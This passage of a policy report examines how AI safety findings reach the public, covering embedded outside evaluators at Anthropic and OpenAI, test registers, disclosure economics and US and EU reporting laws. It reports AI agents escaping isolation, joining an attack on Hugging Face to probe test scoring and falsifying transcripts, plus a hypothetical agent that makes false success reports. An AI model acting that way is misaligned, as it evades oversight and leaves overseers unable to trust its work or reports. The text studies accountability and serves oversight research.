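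Finally, the contract may let the developer block publication. Suppose companies commission ten assessments, four of which find serious problems, and block three of those four. The public can then read seven reports, only one of which describes serious problems, so the rate of serious problems looks like 14% when it is 40%. If the companies must announce every assessment, readers can see that three reports are missing and ask why. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a blocking clause may persuade a reluctant company to take part. That could justify the clause in a first experiment, but it would be a poor basis for routine checks. Charnock and colleagues want companies to guarantee that they can't block findings.

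### METR at Anthropic and at three other companies

METR's three-week pilot on Anthropic's agent monitoring took place in March 2026 and involved one METR employee. METR (2026) reports that the pilot found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published assessment of sabotage risk from its Opus 4.6 model. Anthropic fixed some of them, one within 24 hours.

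The pilot shows that giving outsiders access can produce findings useful to the company, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders can hold the company to account. Anthropic received a 26-page report, while only some METR staff received even a redacted version, so most of the evaluator's colleagues couldn't check the work. The public got a general description. Withholding details of how to evade a monitor is sensible, but METR's public account also doesn't describe any procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a fault.

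METR had more freedom that month when it reviewed the sabotage assessment itself. Anthropic gave it the unredacted text, and METR (2026) judged the redactions by several criteria, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. This let readers get an outside opinion on passages they weren't allowed to see.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report examined the wider question of whether AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought, and examine non-public evidence. They also answered METR's detailed questionnaire. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The public report considered what harm agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

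The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but, in METR's words, "had no editorial control". The report itself didn't need their approval, according to Charnock and colleagues. This is a much better division of power than a general veto, because a company that withholds its evidence can't also withhold METR's conclusion. It can still make the conclusion less convincing by approving only the evidence that favours it. METR also removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't always tell when evidence is thin because a company objected.

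### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outside investigators after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices in July and August. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, was under contract to METR.

OpenAI limited the outside evaluators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and their investigation covered seven agreed questions about how the agents had acted, cooperated and reasoned. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs, so the report covers the agents much more than the people responsible for them.

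Within those limits, the investigation found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test scored them. The team had more than 70,000 messages and files to study, along with about 1,300 very long transcripts of individual agents' work. To finish in six days, each of the three people would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, so they left much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated. Charnock and colleagues point out that the team also could not query the model involved.

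OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. After the team raised questions about the data and noted gaps, the company invited them back twice and supplied a more complete set of transcripts. The extra time allowed the investigators to correct at least one mistake. On the last visit, they learned that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of an agent. If the contract had limited them to two days, the error might have gone into the published report.

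OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. In principle, this right covered most of the report, because almost everything the team learned on site was non-public. The company seems to have used it with restraint. It removed some quantities and allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private report. The team paraphrased other extracts and marked the paraphrases. The team stated on the first page that, except where the text noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

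OpenAI also influenced the report more subtly, through its comments on the draft. In response, the team made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Edits to emphasis and tone can soften a conclusion without removing any facts, and readers don't have the earlier draft to compare. Wijk and colleagues stand by their substantive conclusions, and the published report is unflattering to OpenAI.

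The terms were stricter in another pilot at the same company that summer. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring of its agents between 21 July and 11 August. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has repaired all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. OpenAI received 61 pages, and the public received a broad summary in October. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The same two organisations therefore produced a fairly open report and a fairly closed one for the same client within a few weeks, so readers can't infer an evaluator's terms from its reputation.

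### How much to publish and whom to warn

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, set out four levels of public disclosure. At the first level, the public doesn't learn that an assessment took place. At the second, the evaluator names the company and gives the purpose and dates of the assessment, but no findings. Some people may take this notice as a sign that there are no problems. The third level is a summary report, which adds the main findings, the access the evaluator had and the limits of the work. Because the summary is short, the company may press the evaluator to leave out a near miss that exposed a serious weakness, on the grounds that it did no harm. The fourth level is a detailed report, which also includes the methods, evidence and reasoning so that other researchers can disagree with it.

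They recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter. California's SB 53 sets a similar default schedule for developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Under their proposal, the company would respond to each report by publishing which recommendations it accepts, a timetable for carrying them out, and its reasons for declining the others.

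Publication alone would often be too slow. A quarterly report on the accounting agent could appear after its launch, so the evaluator also needs the right to warn someone who can act before then. Charnock and colleagues describe four options for handling such warnings: no formal procedure, a named senior employee, an independent body such as the board, or a government body. A senior employee can act fast but may play down bad news or lack the authority to do anything costly. A board has more authority, but the contract needs to define which concerns are serious enough to reach it. If concerns could go to a government body, companies might not volunteer for evaluation at all.

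They propose making one senior employee accountable for each finding and sending serious or unresolved ones to the board or an equivalent body. They treat escalation to government as a next step if everything inside the company has failed. This seems right as long as the evaluator can contact the board directly. If the senior employee decides what counts as unresolved, that employee becomes the new gatekeeper. An evaluator whose work has ended also may not know whether the company fixed the problem. Charnock and colleagues think continuous assessments are already justified, partly for this reason.

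### What the companies promised and what they signed

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors. On 12 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that in contract negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations.

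Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR employees now have access roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. The table compares the two arrangements with what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

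| Term | Recommendation | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and documents | The same access as staff who do similar work | Close to that, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, code, data and documents, depending on the assessment |
| Staff | Interviews, meetings and internal messages | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo and Transluce may talk to approved staff |
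| Duration | Continuous | Amodei promised ongoing access | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | No veto, narrow redactions, and METR may dispute them in public | Public reports are planned, with time for OpenAI to respond to findings first |

Anthropic's terms come close to the recommendation, but the exclusions still matter. As described earlier, Meta's lawyers commented on research drafts, and the company then claimed privilege over the comments. If something similar happened at Anthropic, METR could read the final draft but not the legal advice that shaped it. The freedom to publish is also specific to METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

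OpenAI's programme falls further short. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI set up the programme voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

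The rule about staff is the most worrying. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer with an unwelcome finding would therefore have to reveal herself to the company before she could discuss it with Apollo. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed the researcher who was METR's main contact there. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. It expects to deepen the relationships over time.

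Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat the scoring, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. There is a case for starting small, because a team can probably learn a good deal about one set of tests in that time and a narrow question is easier to answer well. But the team may have no way to report a worrying discovery that falls outside the question.

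OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the findings are made public, which is one of seven principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could use, such as the invoice attack, but delaying the finding that the accounting agent made false reports would mostly help the launch.

### Audits required by law or by pledge

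Voluntary contracts don't cover companies that decline to sign them. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The framework must also describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models.

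An annual compliance audit checks only whether a company did what it promised. Suppose the invented company were large enough for the Illinois law to apply and its framework promised tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons. An auditor could confirm that the company ran every promised test, but the 39 false reports would remain in their folder because the framework never mentioned them. The audit would still be valuable if the company had skipped a test. But an embedded evaluator who is free to follow an unexpected result can find problems that nobody anticipated when writing the framework.

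The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader but weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it in September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that its November programme supports its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. If both points are right, a company can keep its pledge under the accord while giving outsiders much less than employee-level access.

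### Can a company pick its own independent auditor?

Under the Illinois law the developer hires its auditor, and Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators. Suppose three evaluators are equally skilled but differ in what they think deserves a prominent warning. One would highlight 90% of serious flaws, another 70% and the third 50%. If someone assigned them to companies at random, they would highlight 70% of serious flaws on average. If every company chose the evaluator that highlights the fewest, the figure would fall to 50%, even if no evaluator changed its report to please a client.

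Evaluators may also adjust to what they think companies will tolerate. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, that they knew a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. Refusing a fee removed only part of the pressure, because METR still needed future access.

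The record since then is somewhat reassuring. METR published a damaging account of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI signed another agreement with it three months later. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access after METR had found faults in the company's monitoring. Neither company appears to have shut METR out for reporting bad news. Nobody outside the companies can know whether a harsher report would have led them to end METR's access, and that includes the evaluators who will write the next report.

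Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult when the work requires the company's models, laptops and offices. Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but a bank can't choose its inspector or decline to renew the arrangement. Rules on evaluators' later employment also help. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

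The most direct remedy would be for companies to pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators, so that an evaluator would have no reason to please a particular client. Companies would have good reason to want a say over who enters their offices, and they could be given the right to reject a named person for a stated conflict of interest.

### One evaluator for everyone

METR took part in the pilot at Anthropic, the Frontier Risk Report and both of the summer's assessments at OpenAI, and by December 2026 it had new agreements with both companies. If METR overlooks a finding, or decides that the evidence is too weak to publish, the public may never hear of it, because other evaluators usually can't see the same systems. METR therefore comes close to being a single gatekeeper for what the public learns about some internal systems, though it can't stop a finding from circulating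 inside the company.

Even a competent evaluator such as METR can miss serious flaws. Suppose each evaluator has a 70% chance of noticing a given flaw. If two examine the same system and make independent mistakes, there is a 91% chance that at least one will notice it. If they divide the systems between them, the chance stays at 70%. OpenAI's four assessors mostly have different tasks. Apollo studies whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it, Goodfire analyses models during training, and Transluce reviews OpenAI's own tests. METR's two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, partly overlap with Apollo's. For most questions, OpenAI probably still has only one outside assessor.

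A report that names two organisations doesn't necessarily contain two independent opinions. Redwood's researcher worked on the Hugging Face investigation under contract to METR, on the same team and with the same data. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves, and attackers have already tried to break into METR's systems.

Few organisations can do this work, and adding a weak evaluator just to have a second could produce false alarms and false comfort. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators' capacity to grow and suggest using several organisations where necessary. They also suggest that an evaluator's colleagues who work outside the company periodically review the findings. This would help prevent the evaluator from growing too close to its hosts, provided those colleagues are allowed to read the findings. A company could also give a second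 organisation a sample of METR's questions each quarter, with the same access but without METR's answers, and let both publish where they disagreed.

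## Duties to publish that are fixed before the result is known

Before anyone runs a test or knows whether the result will be welcome, a law or the company itself can set what the company must publish. Unlike outside evaluation, this duty doesn't depend on what the company lets outsiders examine. A gatekeeper who dislikes the result then has to break a rule to hide it, whereas without the duty she could simply not publish it.

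### Why silence should give a company away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that sellers will disclose even mediocre results voluntarily, because buyers think the worst of a seller who keeps quiet. If so, duties to publish may be unnecessary.

Imagine five companies that have each tested their accounting agent on impossible tasks. The agents made up figures in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of them, respectively. Customers know that all five companies have a result and know the range, but not which company has which result. A company may withhold its result but can't misreport it.

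If all five companies keep quiet, customers expect any of their agents to make up figures 50% of the time, the average for the group. The two best companies gain by publishing because their rates are lower than that. The average among the silent three is then 70%, so the company at 50% publishes too. That leaves two companies with an average of 80%, so the one at 70% also publishes. Only the worst company stays silent, and customers can infer that its rate is the highest. Economists call this process unravelling.

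It works only if publishing costs little and lying is impossible or too risky. Customers also have to notice the silence and think about it, which the accountants' clients may never do. Above all, they have to know that the company has a result.

### Why it often doesn't

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the condition that outsiders know whether a company has a result. A company with a bad result can then pass for one with no result.

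Suppose each company in the example has only an even chance of having run the test. Out of 100 companies, 50 have no result to publish, and their agents make up figures 50% of the time on average. Another 20 have tested their agents and found rates of 70% or 90%. If those 20 don't publish, customers expect a rate of about 59% from the 70 companies that haven't published. A company at 50% still publishes, because 50% is better than 59%. The companies at 70% and 90% don't, so the unravelling stops there, and customers expect even the worst agent on the market to be only slightly worse than average.

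The same thing happens when a test gives a plain pass or fail. Suppose a system is unsafe with probability 0.2, and companies run an accurate test half the time and publish only passes. Of a hundred systems, 20 are unsafe. The companies test 50 systems, of which 40 pass, and they publish those 40 results. The other 60 systems have no published result, and they include all 20 unsafe ones. A missing result therefore raises the probability that a system is unsafe from 0.2 to 20/60, or one third. That justifies some caution, but most systems without a published result are still safe, so a company can withhold a failed test without revealing that its system failed.

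A public register of tests removes this cover. If it shows that the company ran the test but the company publishes no result, the system must be one of the ten that failed, so the probability rises to 1. If the register shows that nobody ran the test, the probability stays at 0.2.

Testing more systems helps surprisingly little by comparison. Even if companies tested 90% of systems, one with no published result would still have a 29% chance of being safe, enough for a spokesperson to argue that it might be.

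Real tests are sometimes wrong, so silence after a registered test is less damning than it would be if the test were perfect. Suppose 20 out of a hundred systems are unsafe, and the test fails 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Then 16 unsafe systems and 8 safe ones fail, and a company's silence means its system has a two-thirds probability of being unsafe. A company with a good explanation for its failed test would do better to publish the result with the explanation.

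### What a register entry has to fix

At the invented company, the engineer would make his entry before running the test. He would write that he plans to give the agent 60 tasks with a missing file, compare its reports with the log, count how often it claims success, and finish within two weeks. Someone the head of research does not control would keep the entry.

Each detail makes it harder to quietly suppress a result in one particular way. The number of tasks shows whether somebody cut the test short. Because the measure is planned in advance, the company can't instead announce that the agent completes 95% of ordinary tasks. The end date shows any delay. If the company abandons the test, the entry stays in the register with a reason.

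The register also has to show repeated attempts. If an unsafe agent has a 30% chance of passing a weak test, a company that runs three independent versions of the test has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one pass to publish. That pass would be genuine, but readers would judge it very differently if they could see two other entries with no results.

An entry can omit details that would help attackers. For the test of hidden text in invoices, the public version could list only "payment security, 30 attempts" and the dates, while a regulator or outside evaluator holds the full plan.

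The obvious way to cheat is to run the test first and register it only if it goes well. Medical researchers would find this difficult, because a large trial needs hundreds of patients, several hospitals and an ethics committee, but an engineer can run 60 tasks in an afternoon without anyone noticing. A company could reduce the temptation by refusing to rely on unregistered tests in its release decisions or public claims. An outside evaluator could also compare the register with records of what the company's computers had run.

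### What medicine learned from registers

The best-known evidence that companies publish selectively comes from antidepressant trials. Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their trial plans in advance and all the results afterwards. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs, involving 12,564 patients, with what medical journals had published.

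The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published with a conclusion that matched the FDA's. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 (94%), whereas the FDA found them in 38 of 74 (51%). The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full record did, though every drug still beat placebo in the FDA's data.

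The FDA had the complete record throughout, but this did little to correct what doctors read. Turner and colleagues could make the comparison only because outsiders could get the FDA's reviews, some through freedom of information requests.

In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and other colleagues looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, which the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. Leading journals had been refusing unregistered trials since 2005, and a 2007 law required companies to register most drug trials and post their results. The FDA considered 15 of the trials positive, and journals reported all of them accurately. Journals also reported seven of the 15 negative trials accurately, compared with roughly one in ten for the older drugs. The published record still exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit, but by about half as much as it had for the older drugs.

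*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had publicly registered their main measure in advance.

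None of this proves that registration caused these changes. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Their follow-up covered only four drugs, and the 2008 paper had embarrassed the industry in the meantime. In the heart trials, registration began for everyone at about the same time as routine care improved, and better care makes it harder for a new drug to show an improvement. However, Kaplan and Irvin found that neither industry funding nor a change in what researchers compared the drugs with explained the drop.

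Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the registered main one. If the researchers had not registered a main measure, they could have presented that benefit as the main result, and few readers would have known.

Enforcement has been poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law. Researchers had reported results for 41% within the one-year deadline and for 64% when late reports were included. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not collected any. The register still let three academics count the missing results and identify who had failed to report them, which nobody could have done for antidepressants without the FDA's files.

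### Three sets of rules for frontier AI

California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. After the amendment, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the two laws' sections on public reports are almost word for word the same.

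In Europe, a developer can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that it complies with the AI Act, though it may also show compliance in other ways. The European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
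|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets from large developers | The safety framework and, at release, summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | The same | Summaries of the framework and the Model Report, where assessing or reducing systemic risk requires it |
| What only officials get | Incident reports, and summaries of risk assessments for internal use | The same | The full Model Report and incident reports |
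| What the developer may remove | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other legal duties | The same | From the public summary, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards; from the full Model Report, only what national security law requires |
| An unfavourable test | Public summary, if the framework called for the test and the company releases the model | The same | Full result to officials, if relevant to systemic risk |
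| An abandoned test | No express duty | No express duty | No express duty, but officials may ask for records of key decisions |

None of the three sets up a register of planned tests, but they all fix some duties before the result is known. A company that has promised a particular test in its framework can't easily pretend that it never meant to run it.

**Unreleased models.** The California and New York laws both require a public report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available for outsiders to use. Lending it to an evaluator doesn't count. If a company gets an alarming result and keeps the model inside, it therefore doesn't have to publish a report on it. It must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A California developer can specify a different reasonable schedule by writing to the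 state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services must agree to the change.

These rules partly fill the gap in OpenAI's own publication promise, which also applies only when a model is released. Officials will now receive some information about the most capable internal models, but outsiders won't, because both states exempt these summaries and incident reports from their public records laws. A researcher therefore couldn't get the files needed to repeat the antidepressant study for AI by comparing what companies told officials with what they told everyone else.

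California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large developer that releases a model to summarise in its report the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can't leave out one of those assessments because the result was bad, but it writes the summary itself, so it can still soften the wording. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

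Much then depends on the framework, which the company also writes, because a vague one gives it few results that it must report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it impossible to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already listed. The scores measure written commitments rather than practice, involve judgement, and predate the frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic issued in 2026. Low scores may also be natural for a young field, as Stelling and colleagues say.

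OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework illustrates this with harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence an election. It calls the company's approach to measuring that risk exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but OpenAI may then have little to report at launch.

Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that published three reassuring results and left out a fourth, alarming one might break this rule even if its framework never mentioned the fourth test. This is probably the closest either law comes to a general duty to mention unfavourable tests. The rule is weaker than a register because a prosecutor must first learn that the fourth test exists.

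The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* calls for much more disclosure, but mostly to officials. A company sends its Model Report to the European AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office already has an interim report and accepts that the company is acting in good faith. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, including the tasks, the scoring and the methods testers used to draw out the model's abilities.

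The smallest requirement, and perhaps the most useful, is that the company include at least five random samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs for each relevant evaluation. Officials can ask for more. If the Code applied to the accounting agent's test, five transcripts chosen at random from the 60 would include at least one false report 99.6% of the time. The head of research could still write that the agent "sometimes reports completion too early", but the official reading this would very likely see the made-up figures too.

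In the Model Report, a company must also explain to the AI Office changes that affect whether safeguards work. The Code's example is a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read, which was the subject of Balesni's proposal at OpenAI in the dispute that ended with three dismissals. The duty applies whether or not the company's staff feel free to discuss the change with outsiders.

Abandoned tests remain a weak point because a company could say that a test it stopped halfway produced no result. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, but the Office has to know enough to make that request.

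New York and California handle redactions better than the European Code in one respect, because their rules let readers know that something is missing. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires a developer to describe what kind of material it has removed from a public document and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away. The developer must also keep the complete version for five years. California requires the same. The European Code lets a company cut sensitive material from its public summary without marking the cuts.

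### Reporting an incident

Incident reports have stricter deadlines, but the definitions of an incident leave out most bad test results. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a collection of AI laws, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps the 24-hour rule and shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. The 72 hours start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't gain time by delaying the formal decision to call something an incident.

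The Code's deadlines depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities.

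In both states, if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, that can count as an incident, unless it happens during an evaluation designed to bring out such deception. This exception makes sense, because these evaluations are meant to find deception and the developer shouldn't have to report an emergency every time one does. But a company can therefore learn from a test that its model deceives people and have no incident to report. Whether anyone outside the company hears of the result then depends on the framework and on whether the company releases the model.

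The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the definitions matter. Under the Code, the cyberattack would seem to fall under the five-day deadline. In California, a lawyer could argue either side. Nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars of damage, so the attack would probably have to count as deception that undermined OpenAI's controls. The agents did get round the barriers between them, but they did so during an evaluation meant to test hacking, not deception.

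Somebody inside the company has to make that argument first. Under OpenAI's framework, staff investigate a possible incident and then analyse whether the law requires a report. If they decide that it doesn't, officials may never learn that the question came up. The two states also let members of the public report incidents, which partly bypasses the company's decision, but officials only have to review developers' reports.

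The public will get even less information than officials do. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents from 2027, and New York's office must do so from 2028. Both must anonymise and combine the information, so a reader might learn that there were four incidents but not whose models were involved.

Fines for breaking the rules are small by these companies' standards. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, California can charge up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, which would earn just over $500 million a year. New York allows up to $3 million for repeated violations. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or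 €15 million, whichever is higher. As the drug trials showed, however, even a large potential fine has little effect if nobody imposes it.

New York could go further without a new law. Its office may consider adding reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency. On a plain reading, these could include a register of planned tests. California's law does not give its emergency office such broad power.

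### Whether a duty to publish discourages testing

Requiring a company to publish every result gives it a new reason not to look for bad ones, which is a serious objection to such a duty.

The system in the earlier example is unsafe with probability 0.2. Suppose customers will buy it only if they think that probability is at most 0.25. Without a duty to publish, customers put the probability at one third when a company is silent, so a silent company sells nothing and has good reason to run the test in the hope of a pass it can publish. If a law requires companies to publish every test they run, and all of them comply, customers know that a silent company hasn't tested. They put the probability back at 0.2 and buy. Running the test would give the company a one-in-five chance of losing its market, a risk it can avoid by not testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite,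 1985) shows with a more general model that mandatory disclosure can discourage testing in this way.

A register doesn't stop a company from avoiding bad findings by not testing, since it would only show that no test took place. The remedy is to require testing as well as publication. The FDA, for example, won't approve a new drug without trials, so a company can't protect its market by not running them. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* similarly requires a full assessment of systemic risks before a model goes on the market. California and New York require large developers to follow frameworks that the developers write themselves, so each company has to do only the testing it has promised. A company that wants to avoid bad news can promise less, but it must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, which at least makes the weaker promise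 visible.

Fear of exposure can discourage research even where there is no duty to publish. Two former Meta researchers say the company's lawyers restricted what they could study after internal documents leaked. A company may fear a routine report less than a leak, because its rivals have to publish similar reports and it has time to explain its own. The Code also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should ease lawyers' concerns a little.

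The objection is most convincing for small exploratory tests. Engineers need to try things quickly, and many early results are wrong. If every half-formed idea required a public entry, staff would try fewer of them, and important entries would be hard to find among thousands of trivial ones. The duty should therefore begin at a point that a gatekeeper can't easily move, such as when a test covers the version due for release or when anybody cites its result in a release decision. The engineer at the invented company could try ten impossible tasks without telling anyone. Before running 60 on the version due to launch in six weeks, he would have to register the test, and the head of research would have to account for the result, whatever it was.

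## How companies and governments differ as gatekeepers

Under the new laws on AI, companies send many safety findings to government offices, which then decide what the public learns. Some governments also test AI models themselves. Governments have withheld safety findings too, sometimes about technology they had built, although officials may seem safer gatekeepers than executives because they rarely own shares in the companies involved.

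### What Soviet engineers knew before Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Four months later, Soviet experts told a meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna that the operators had broken a series of rules. The agency's safety advisers, a group called INSAG, found this plausible. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, they put much more weight than before on the reactor's design, including faults that Soviet engineers had known about for years. The report reprints an investigation by a Soviet state commission.

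One of those faults was in the shutdown system. Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going. In this Soviet design, the RBMK, most rods had graphite attached below the absorbing part. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rod came back down and the graphite pushed the water out, the reaction sped up at the bottom of the core before the absorbing part could slow it.

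The danger depended on how many rods were already partly in the core. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15. The commission found that with only seven, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds. According to a calculation made after the accident, the core had the equivalent of eight rods shortly before the explosion.

Engineers had several warnings:

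- In November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant released radioactivity. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel, but the members of a commission set up afterwards understood that the reactor's design was responsible. They called for a faster shutdown system.
- In 1980 a design institute listed conditions that made the reactor less stable, including having few rods in the core.
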